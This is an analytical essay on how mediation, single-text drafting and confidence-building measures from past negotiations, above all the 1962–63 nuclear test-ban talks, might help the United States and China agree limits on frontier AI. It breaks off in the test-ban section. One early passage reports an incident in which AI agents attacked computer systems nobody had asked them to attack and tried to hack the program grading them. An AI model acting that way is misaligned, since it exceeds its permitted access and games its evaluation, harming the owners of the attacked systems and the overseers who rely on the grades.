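# Lessons from mediated international negotiations for reaching agreement on frontier AI

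## What would have to be agreed on frontier AI, and why rivals fail to agree

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, largely in the United States and China. Researchers, and more recently the heads of some of these companies, have proposed limits on how fast or how far development should go. Rival states have faced comparable problems over nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate. A mediator, a particular way of drafting the text or a series of small first steps helped them reach agreement in some of those cases, but the same methods failed in others. Whether that experience is useful for AI depends on what the parties would be agreeing to and what stops them from agreeing now.

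### The parties

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat the United States and China as essential to any agreement. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar American lead of around seven months. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

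The leading labs are parties too, because a few private companies, rather than governments, decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect*). States keep their power over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but the two groups have different incentives and no common plan. Foreign governments may not distinguish much between a lab and its home government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google DeepMind. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

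Other states matter mainly because development could continue there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to follow if the United States and China lead jointly, whether for security, for access to AI infrastructure or under pressure from sanctions. That may be optimistic. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations count in which seven wealthy countries had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives and a hundred states had joined none.

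### Why some want limits

Scher and colleagues fear that developers will build artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. They think human extinction is a plausible result and want a halt that could last decades.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, wants something milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand the systems. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

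But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires a deal with China. People who want limits therefore disagree about whether an international agreement is essential or only helpful.

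### Three kinds of limit

A limit is verifiable if the other parties can check a party's compliance without relying on its word. Current proposals differ considerably in how close their limits come to being verifiable.

**A cap on training computation.** Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on specialised chips, and more computation generally yields a more capable model. Scher and colleagues propose two compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. They would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. By the estimates they use, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the cap would forbid new training at the scale of models that companies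 released in 2025. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can count. But a cap does not stop progress because, as Finke notes, better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can do with a fixed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict some research.

**A ban on a named capability or use.** In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a ban is easy to state and doesn't affect most of the industry, but it is much harder to check, since a human who approves every recommendation within a second is arguably "involved". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,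 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the commitment would work, so it cannot yet be verified.

**An agreement could require a delay or test before the next model.** Amodei's proposed legislation would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. It would also require outside testing and let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between the proposed wait and Anthropic's own to competition and pressure from investors. If so, the gap is a small example of the general problem that a lab may be willing to accept a rule for everyone that it will not accept alone.

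The waiting period would also postpone superintelligence by less than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They find that the effect is limited because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are of the same order, but both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other.

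### When a deal exists

A party's no-deal outcome is what it expects if the talks fail. It sets the least that the party will accept.

The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asks why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find some settlement that both prefer. Suppose two players can keep $100 if they agree how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

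More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A's chance of winning be p, and let the costs of fighting be a for A and b for B. A prefers any share above p − a to a fight, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between those two points to a fight, and the range is a + b wide. This assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize finely.

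The same arithmetic applies to a race to build AI, provided the race harms both sides in ways that a deal would prevent. That harm might include accidents caused by haste, wasted money and a higher risk of conflict. Every number in the table below is invented. Two states compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for the wealth and influence that come from advanced AI.

| Invented case | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Deals both prefer to the race |
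| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both think A has a 60% chance of winning; the race costs each side 15 | 45 | 25 | A gets between 45 and 75 |
| Each thinks its own chance is 80%; the race costs each side 15 | 65 | 65 | None |
| Each thinks its own chance is 80%; the race costs each side 35 | 45 | 45 | A gets between 45 and 55 |

In the middle case, the two sides together want 130, but there is only 100 to share. In the last case, they are just as overconfident but think the race is more dangerous, so there is again a narrow range of deals both would accept.

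This matters for AI because people disagree widely about how harmful racing is. A government that sees little danger in the race, or expects faster progress to bring large gains for everyone, may prefer no deal to any limit. Negotiating technique cannot change that preference. A deal would become possible only if the government came to see the risks differently or was offered something else it valued. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

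### Why rivals miss a deal that would suit both

Even if a range exists, rational states might fail to reach a deal inside it. Fearon gives three possible reasons and finds two of them convincing.

**Private information** is what one party knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. It obstructs agreement mainly because each party gains by misleading the other, since a state that looks stronger or readier to fight gets better terms. Without that incentive, the parties could simply tell each other the facts. In a simple model by Fearon, A makes a demand without knowing how much B wants to avoid a war. Letting B announce anything it likes beforehand changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, because B would always say whatever brought the smallest demand.

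Telling the truth can also weaken the side that tells it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said it was stronger, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it harder for Japan to win.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's theory to AI, observes that satellites can show roughly how much data-centre capacity a rival has, but not what algorithms it runs. Rivals know even less when labs keep their best models for internal use. Like Japan, a lab that wanted to prove how far ahead it was might have to reveal the methods that gave it the lead.

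**A commitment problem** arises when an agreement fails because both sides know that one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets or ill will. In the first invented case above, suppose the two states settle on 60 for A and 40 for B, and A's next model then raises A's chance of winning a contest to 95%. B can now expect to win only 5 from a contest, less than the 15 it would lose by contesting, so A can reopen the deal and demand almost everything. B can foresee this. If the prize yields benefits over many years, B may do better to contest A's lead today, while doing so is still worth 25, than to accept a fair share that lasts only until A's next model.

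Fearon derives the condition for a state facing a single permanent shift in power. It prefers to fight now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. When δ is close to 1 the right-hand side almost vanishes, so for a patient state even a moderate shift can be enough. Fearon's gloss on this is that the declining state does not fear a later attack so much as the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

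Patell and Guest think that AI could produce an extreme version of this problem. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way against all others, it might not keep its earlier promises. The penalties that deter a government today could look trivial next to what it stood to gain from breaking its promises. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders may take over or power may change the current ones. Rivals often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but this gives no protection if one betrayal permanently decides the outcome.

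How severe this problem is depends on facts that nobody has established. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that such an advantage is technically possible, and a rival would need less reassurance if it shared that doubt. But Finke assumes that little beyond their reputations would hold the great powers to an agreement.

Agreement is also harder when a concession would weaken a state in the next round of talks. Fearon notes that this can happen with territory, which is often a source of military strength. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to Stalin partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Likewise, a state that accepts a cap on computing power, or gives up chips, loses some of its means of resisting the next demand.

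**Issues that are hard to divide** are the reason Fearon finds least convincing. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, and only one country can be first to build superintelligence, but states can usually reach an intermediate settlement by paying each other or linking one issue to another. Most of the terms for AI are numbers that can be adjusted, such as a compute threshold or a waiting period of 14 or 90 days. The advantage of being first looks indivisible. A leader could in principle offer to share the benefits, but the follower would object that it could not rely on the offer, which is the commitment problem again.

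### Three techniques, and a test for borrowing them

In mediation, a third party helps the others reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Mediation helps most directly with private information, because each side may tell a mediator things it would hide from its rival. A mediator can also suggest trades when an issue seems hard to divide. Mediation helps much less with a commitment problem, because solving Fearon's version of it would require a third party able to guarantee the agreement, and a mediator as such has no power to do so.

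In single-text drafting, a mediator or the chair of the talks keeps one draft and revises it in response to the parties' criticisms until they accept or reject it as a whole. This suits issues that are hard to divide, because a party can concede on compute thresholds in return for a gain on waiting periods in the same package. The criticisms may also reveal what each party cares about most.

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as notice, a visit or a hotline, that lowers fear of surprise or shows intent without limiting capability. It addresses private information. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This could backfire if a government learned that its rival was further ahead than it had feared. Such steps may also ease a commitment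 problem indirectly by helping to prepare for verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. They are weak proof of intentions. Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state could feign restraint until it was strong enough to abandon it.

All three techniques have worked before, but a lesson from those successes carries over to frontier AI only if the condition that made the technique work is also present for AI. Chesterman contrasts the ozone layer, where states acted quickly, with the climate, where action has been difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement, and sees AI as a faster problem with no consensus at all. If a technique worked for ozone only because governments already accepted that the danger was real, it would fail for AI as long as they did not accept that AI was dangerous. Testing a lesson therefore means identifying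 what the technique depended on in each historical case, then looking for the same condition in Washington, Beijing and the labs.

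## What a mediator can change in a negotiation

Besides having no power to impose a deal, a mediator needs the disputants' permission and must deal with more than one of them, according to Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*. A government that only advises its own ally is therefore not mediating. Third parties also do several neighbouring jobs:

| Job | What the third party does |
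| --- | --- |
| Good offices | Provides a meeting place or other practical support and stays out of the substance |
| Chairing | Presides over a multilateral negotiation, and may mediate as well |
| Mediation | Takes part in the talks with the parties' consent, while they remain free to refuse any deal |
| Arbitration | Hears both sides and issues a decision that binds them |
| Guaranteeing | Promises to punish whoever breaks the agreement, or to protect the victim |
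| Inspection | Gathers evidence on whether the parties keep the agreement |

One state can do several of these jobs, but doing one well is weak evidence that it can do another. For example, even a skilled mediator between the United States and China would probably be too weak to guarantee a deal between them.

The political scientists Saadia Touval and William Zartman identified three roles that a mediator can play. It may carry messages, which researchers call facilitation. It may formulate its own proposals, such as a higher compute threshold in return for a longer waiting period. Or it may add pressure and reward, by threatening sanctions or offering aid. Researchers call this last role manipulation, though it includes ordinary promises of money and security. Touval and Zartman thought that mediators usually care about the terms of a deal, and that a third party needs leverage to become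 a mediator.

### Ripeness

Zartman also developed the idea of ripeness. A conflict is ripe when the parties find the present course costly and see a possible way out through negotiation. He calls it a mutually hurting stalemate when neither side can win and both are suffering. In bargaining terms, both sides do badly without a deal, so more deals would leave both better off.

How much a mediator must do depends on whether a stalemate already exists. Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, could not reward or punish anyone when he mediated between Indonesia and the rebels of Aceh in 2005. Beardsley thinks the 2004 tsunami and Indonesia's military gains had already created momentum for peace, which Ahtisaari helped turn into an agreement. In Bosnia, earlier mediators without much leverage had failed to stop the war. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke succeeded in 1995 while NATO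 was bombing Serbian positions, so outside force helped create the stalemate.

A conflict is ripe when the parties are ready to negotiate a settlement, but people usually recognise this only afterwards. If the only evidence of ripeness is whether talks succeeded, the idea explains nothing. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was followed by a peace agreement in Aceh, but in Sri Lanka, which it also struck, civil war resumed within two years. To be useful, the idea needs signs that an observer can look for before talks begin, such as leaders admitting that their present course is too harmful to continue.

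Ripeness is harder to judge for AI than for war because most of the feared harms lie in the future, so governments have to rely on forecasts rather than count their dead. The American and Chinese decision to open a dialogue is weak evidence of ripeness, since states also enter talks to stall.

### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate. He sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight if there was no settlement. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Galtieri had reason to doubt it, because Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to believe it whether or not it was true.

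Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that even a neutral mediator does not help if the mediator simply wants to avoid war. The following example uses invented numbers and simplifies Kydd's model by giving one side only two choices.

State A holds 60 points of a 100-point prize and state B holds 40. B may be ready to fight for more, or it may be bluffing. A can concede 20 points, which always prevents war and leaves A with 40. If A stands firm and B is bluffing, A keeps 60. If A stands firm and B fights, A expects 10 points (a 40% chance of winning all 100, minus the 30 it loses by fighting). In 100 such crises, B would fight in 30. Standing firm therefore gives A 45 points on average, compared with 40 for conceding, so A stands firm and 30 of the crises end in war.

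Now add a mediator, M, whose own sources on B's intentions are right four times in five.

| What M's sources report | Crises in which B would fight | Crises in which B is bluffing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "B will fight" (38 crises) | 24 | 14 |
| "B is bluffing" (62 crises) | 6 | 56 |

If M passes on these reports honestly and A believes them, A concedes in 38 crises and stands firm in 62. Only 6 wars follow instead of 30, and A is better off too, with an average of about 49.

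But suppose M cares only about preventing war, and its sources report that B is bluffing. If M tells A this, A stands firm and the chance of war is about one in ten. If M lies and warns that B will fight, A concedes and there is no war. So M will give this warning whatever its sources report. A can work this out, so it ignores M and stands firm, and the 30 wars still happen.

M becomes believable if it also cares about what A keeps. Suppose that M loses 30 points if there is a war. When M's sources report that B is bluffing and M honestly tells A, A has a 90% chance of keeping 20 more points and a 10% risk of war. M prefers to be honest as long as each point that A keeps is worth more than about 0.16 points to M. Above about 2.6 points, M would be too partisan to be believable, because it would urge A to stand firm even when B was likely to fight. A mediator biased towards B has even more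 reason than a neutral one to exaggerate B's resolve.

In Kydd's full model, B's costs of fighting vary continuously and A can make a concession of any size. In his numerical example, the mediator's sources are right only 60% of the time. By his formulas, the mediator must then value each point A keeps about 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as A does. The less reliable the sources, the closer the mediator's preferences must be to A's.

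Kydd's example of a successful mediator is Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who went to Belgrade in 1999 during NATO's bombing of Serbia. Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia, so the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic could believe Russian warnings of a NATO ground invasion. Other scholars dispute this account. Andrew Stigler argues that Russia no longer shared Milosevic's aims by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

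Suitable mediators are also hard to find, because those who know one side well tend to sympathize with it. Haig could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but that same history made him useless to Argentina. Similarly, few people or governments know Washington well enough to judge American resolve and also lean towards China enough for Beijing to believe them.

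A mediator's bias helps convey a threat but seems to hinder reassurance. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) uses a later model to examine who can credibly tell each side that the other will cooperate. In a single round of talks, this takes a mediator who cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and is not too averse to conflict. A mediator who favours one side or only wants cooperation is not credible. Talks on AI would probably need to convey both that a rival will keep racing without a deal and that it will keep its word if there is one, and the same mediator may not be able to do both.

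Mediators can have other reasons to be honest. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deceiving the parties is riskier for democratic governments, because a free press is more likely to expose them.

### When a go-between adds nothing

Kydd assumes that the mediator has its own sources of information. Often a mediator has only what the parties choose to tell it, and *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) shows how much difference this makes.

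In their example, A makes B a single offer over a prize worth 100 points. War losses would be 10 points for A and either 10 or 50 for B, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can demand 10 points more than it would expect to win in a war before subtracting its losses, and B will accept whether its own losses would be 10 or 50. A can instead demand 50 points more than it would expect to win, which B will accept only if its losses would be 50. The larger demand gives A 10 points more on average, so A makes it and runs a 50% risk of war.

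As in Fearon's model, letting B warn A beforehand changes nothing, because a high-cost B would give the same warning as a low-cost B, in this example to save itself 40 points. A mediator does not remove this incentive to lie. If B expects the mediator to pass on its claim and A to believe it, B has the same reason to lie to the mediator as to A. B can safely tell the mediator the truth if it knows that A will not believe the mediator, but then the truth has no effect on A.

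Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this. If the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs or resolve, and the mediator knows only what they tell it, they can reach the same outcomes by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences are, and for any bargaining procedure in which each state can always choose war over a settlement.

The proof replaces the mediator with a procedure the parties can run themselves. This kind of mediator is in effect a rule that turns two private reports into a proposal, possibly with some randomness. The parties can apply the same rule by announcing their costs openly. If the rule needs randomness, each party names a random number between 0 and 1, and they use the fractional part of the sum, which neither can control. If either party departs from the result, they fight. Announcing costs openly does not undermine the procedure,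 because learning a rival's costs does not change what a state expects to get from a war.

This weakens the common argument that mediation works because parties confide in mediators. Parties may well confide in them, but often only when doing so makes no difference.

The theorem does not apply to mediators who bring their own information. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American official Robert Gates showed both governments US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither would gain from fighting. The theorem also assumes that the parties can talk directly, and some cannot. The United States has no embassy in Iran or North Korea. Before the Oslo accords, Israel's government faced strong domestic opposition to direct talks with the Palestinians, and Norway provided cover for secret talks. Washington and Beijing already talk to each other,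 so a messenger would add less between them.

Finally, the theorem assumes that each party knows what a settlement is worth to it. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models parties who are still finding this out. It shows that a mediator who goes back and forth between private meetings can bring them to an efficient settlement, while a one-off procedure cannot. This model may fit AI rather well, since governments do not yet know how much they would give up by accepting a limit or how much danger it would avert.

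### When it helps to keep a secret

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) reaches a more hopeful result with a different assumption about what the parties hide. In its model, each state hides its own strength, which affects what the other would get from a war.

Suppose again, using invented numbers, that a war destroys 20 points of a prize worth 100. Two equally matched states would each expect 40 from fighting. If a strong state fought a weak one, the strong state would expect 60 and the weak one 20. Each state has a 40% chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. If neither discloses anything, even the best arrangement leads to war 40% of the time.

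Now suppose the two states can announce their strength openly. Two weak states split the prize evenly, but a strong state facing a weak one insists on 60, because it could get that by fighting. This tempts weak states to claim that they are strong. They are deterred only if talks between two self-declared strong states usually collapse, in this case five times in six. Both states are strong in 16 crises out of 100, so about 13 in 100 end in war.

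A mediator can do better by asking each side in private how strong it is, then making proposals that only partly reveal the answers. When a strong state faces a weak one, the mediator proposes a 60–40 split in the strong state's favor three times in four and an even split otherwise. When both claim to be strong, it proposes an even split three times in eight and otherwise walks away. A strong state that receives an even offer is equally likely to be facing a weak rival or a strong one. Fighting is worth 60 against the first and 40 against the second, or 50 on average, so the state may as well accept. A weak state that claims to be strong now gains less against a weak rival, so the mediator can deter the lie while walking away from only 10 of the 16 crises between strong states.

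Wars in this example therefore fall from 40 in 100 to about 13 when the parties disclose their strength, and to 10 when a mediator filters the disclosures. Most of the reduction comes from disclosure, which does not require a mediator.

Hörner and colleagues state when filtering helps in terms of two ratios. One, λ, is the odds that a state is strong, which are 40 to 60, or 2/3, in the example. The other is

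γ = (pθ − ½) / (½ − θ/2)

where θ is the share of the prize that survives a war and p is the share of what survives that a strong state takes from a weak one. The top line is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak rival instead of splitting evenly, and the bottom line is what it loses by fighting an equal. In the example both are 10 points, so γ is 1. When λ is at least γ, an even split always keeps the peace. When it is lower, a mediator beats open talks if γ is below 1 or if λ is above γ/2, meaning that war is very destructive or that strong states are neither rare nor very common.

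AI rivals have both kinds of secrets. How capable a lab's unreleased models are affects who would win a race, so a mediator who filtered that information could help, at least in principle. How much risk a government will tolerate, or how long it could bear a slowdown, concerns what that government itself stands to lose. The Fey–Ramsay result applies to this second kind of secret, so a mediator who knew only what the parties said would add nothing.

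The mediator must also be prepared to walk away. Kydd had objected to earlier models of this type, arguing that a mediator who wants peace will not deliberately let talks fail once it knows enough to save them. Hörner and colleagues accept that without a commitment to quit, mediation may be no better than direct talks, but they argue that real mediators and disputants often see the value of a credible threat to do so. In AI negotiations, quitting would mean letting the race continue. The mediator would also have to keep its secrets from the intelligence services of two great powers.

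They also prove that their mediator prevents war just as often as an arbitrator whose decisions bind the parties. But this result concerns only whether the parties prefer a proposal to fighting on the day they receive it, so it does not address the commitment problem.

### What happened in past crises

Mediators took part in about 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1990, according to figures from the International Crisis Behavior project that Hörner and colleagues cite. Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2003) used the same project's data in *Mediating International Crises* and found that mediated crises were more likely to end in agreement.

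This comparison does not show that mediation caused the agreements. It would understate the effect of mediation if mediators go to the hardest conflicts, and overstate it if disputants call for a mediator once they are ready to settle. Researchers have tried several ways to correct for these biases.

Burcu Savun used a selection model, which jointly estimates whether mediation occurs and whether it succeeds. Fey and Ramsay report her predicted success rates: 1.4% for mediators with no independent information about the disputants, 6% for those with a little, 18% for those with a medium amount and 40% for those with a lot. These rates fit Fey and Ramsay's theorem well, but they may partly reflect leverage, because Savun measured information by a mediator's diplomatic missions, trade and alliances with the disputants, and those ties also bring influence. *Third Party Knowledge and Success in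 Civil War Mediation* (2020), which uses a statistical model with two linked equations, also reports that diplomatic knowledge of the disputants mattered for peace agreements between 1989 and 2005.

Fey and Ramsay reanalysed 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984, comparing different phases of the same dispute. This controls for lasting differences between easy and hard disputes, but mediators may still have arrived at favourable moments. Carrying messages without prior fact-finding had no statistically significant effect on whether a dispute ended (coefficient 0.39, standard error 0.46). Arbitration and efforts to bring about negotiations, taken together, did have a significant effect (0.68, standard error 0.33). Fey and Ramsay take this as support for their theorem, but the support is weak. The estimate for message-carrying is consistent with anything from a 40% cut in the odds of ending a dispute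 to more than a tripling, and the two estimates are not clearly different from each other.

An experiment avoids the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets a mediator. Wilkenfeld and colleagues had 212 undergraduates play out a border dispute based on the one between Ecuador and Peru in 1981. Only mediators who could offer rewards and punishments improved the players' results, but agreement was also more likely with mediators who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board. That second finding is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The players were students at computers, though, so the results may not carry over to governments.

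Pressure from a mediator can produce an agreement, but the agreement may not last. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared Touval and Zartman's three mediator roles in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation was the most effective at producing formal agreements, while facilitation was the most effective at reducing tension lastingly. One explanation, from Beardsley's *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), is that mediation can create artificial incentives to settle, and when the mediator's influence fades and the parties' demands change, the agreement is less durable than one they would have reached alone.

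In Rwanda, outside governments pressed the parties into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, which was weak and slow to arrive. Extremist militias left out of the peace process carried out the genocide in 1994.

Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, dispute the general claim, arguing that the theories behind it either do not imply long-term instability or depend on unrealistic assumptions. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure how the risk of collapse changes over time or how many agreements survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of agreements made under heavy pressure collapse in the first year and 10% of the rest in the second, while the rates for other agreements are 30% and then 5%. The pressured agreements collapse at twice the rate of the others in the second year, yet about 86 of every 100 survive both years, compared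 with 67 of the others. In a reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepts that survival rates make the policy trade-off clearer and that lighter mediation did less for stability than he had first found, but he maintains that the change in risk over time matters.

For AI, that change probably matters most. Beardsley's rule of thumb is that mediators should reserve heavy pressure for stopping imminent mass killing, and apply less when the aim is a peace that can last without outside support. A limit on frontier AI would have to survive elections, new leaders and several generations of models.

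### A checklist for choosing a mediator

- **Access.** Will both sides let the mediator meet, in private, the people who actually decide? For AI these include the heads of labs as well as officials. Access should also continue after the signing. Many people have criticised mediators for getting a deal and leaving others to carry it out, as the HD Centre's *It ain’t over ’til it’s over* recounts.
- **Independent information.** Does the mediator know something relevant that the parties cannot learn from each other? Technical ability to test models might supply it. Nothing similar exists for a leader's private willingness to take risks.
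- **Leverage.** Can the mediator offer or withhold something that both sides value, for as long as the agreement has to last? Few third parties could do this to the United States or China. A study summarised by the Peace Science Digest also counts a softer kind of leverage, which comes from knowledge of the conflict and visible commitment to the process.
- **A reason to be believed.** What would the mediator lose by lying to this particular listener? Sympathy with the listener's position can be an answer, and so can a free press at home. A sincere wish for agreement is not enough.

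## Mediation over nuclear weapons: the test ban, North Korea and Iran

Third parties have helped the United States negotiate over nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1962–63, with North Korea from 2003, and with Iran on and off since 2012. These talks resemble a negotiation over frontier AI in that each side wanted to know what the other was doing at closed sites, and at least one side did not want to show it.

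### The eight-nation memorandum

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Instruments could detect most tests from a distance, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. American and British negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. Soviet negotiators called this espionage, and in November 1961 they proposed that each country rely on its own instruments alone. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was franker in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position" (quoted in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). In Fearon's terms, inspection would have revealed private information that the Soviet Union needed to hide to bargain well on everything else.

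On 16 April 1962 eight countries outside the two alliances offered a compromise. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Their joint memorandum proposed that national observation posts do much of the detecting and that an international commission of scientists study the data. It was much less clear about what should happen when the commission could not identify an event. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962) quotes paragraph 4 as saying that the parties "could invite the Commission to visit their territories". Paragraph 5 then referred back to an "obligation" in paragraph 4, and each side based its interpretation on the word that supported its position.

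| Question | Soviet reading | American and British reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the observation posts? | Each government runs its own | One agreed system, mostly national, perhaps with some international posts |
| What can the commission do? | Study the data that governments choose to send, and ask questions | Set standards, coordinate the posts and decide when an inspection is needed |
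| Must a country admit inspectors? | No, it may invite them if it wishes | Yes, it must invite them when the commission considers it essential |

Valerian Zorin, the head of the Soviet delegation, said in a speech, "It is we who will do this, upon our own invitation." A British delegate quoted him in the Committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Thirteenth Meeting* (1962). The American delegate, Arthur Dean, replied that a country that had just tested a bomb in secret would never invite anyone at that moment. In the Committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighteenth Meeting* (1962), Dean argued that paragraphs 4 and 5 together created a legal duty to invite. Western leaders were privately less sure that this duty existed. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote in *Message From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy* that the right to start an inspection seemed to belong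 to "not the plaintiff but the court or even the defendant".

Both sides said they accepted the memorandum as a basis for talks, but neither gave up its position on inspection. In May 1962, the American delegation described its tactics in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. For four weeks, the delegation had addressed all its statements on the test ban to the memorandum, but had taken care not to abandon any part of the American position or appear to accept anything inconsistent with it. It presented its comments as "mere tentative explorations" and drew up a long list of questions about details. This let it match the Soviet claim to have accepted the text. The delegation expected the tactic to work as long as Soviet negotiators stayed rigid. If they produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum, the Americans would be "in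 difficult position" and would need new instructions.

The eight authors could have explained what the memorandum meant, but according to the telegram they held back because the Americans had turned its interpretation into a direct quarrel between East and West, and they did not want to get involved. In public they asked the nuclear powers to negotiate instead of interpreting. Arthur Lall of India insisted that the memorandum was not very obscure and contained the principles that both sides needed. The powers were using it to maintain their original positions, and Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico complained that they should not.

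The mediators probably had little choice but to stay silent on which reading of their text was correct. They had won a hearing from both superpowers with wording that each could read its own way. Any ruling would have meant declaring one of them wrong, and the mediators had no leverage to enforce it. But their silence also made it easy for both sides to claim they accepted the text, so those claims were almost no evidence of what either would sign.

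The memorandum had some effect. One delegate at the United Nations argued that it had got the talks moving again, because Moscow now accepted an international commission that it might invite onto its territory, while the Western powers accepted a larger role for national stations and fewer inspections. However, a United States delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in June 1962 that a treaty seemed no closer than in March. Both assessments are plausible, since the parties had shifted their positions on less important points but were still deadlocked over compulsory inspection.

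### How many inspections?

By the end of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how often inspectors could come, no longer about whether they could. According to Burr and Montford, the standard American figure had been 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Kennedy administration later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy would consider six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work. Khrushchev offered two or three.

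This gap made a real difference to the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose that 100 tremors a year are unidentified, as the American figure implies, and that five of them are secret tests (an invented number). If inspectors choose tremors at random, 20 inspections have a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, eight have a 35% chance and three have a 14% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors.

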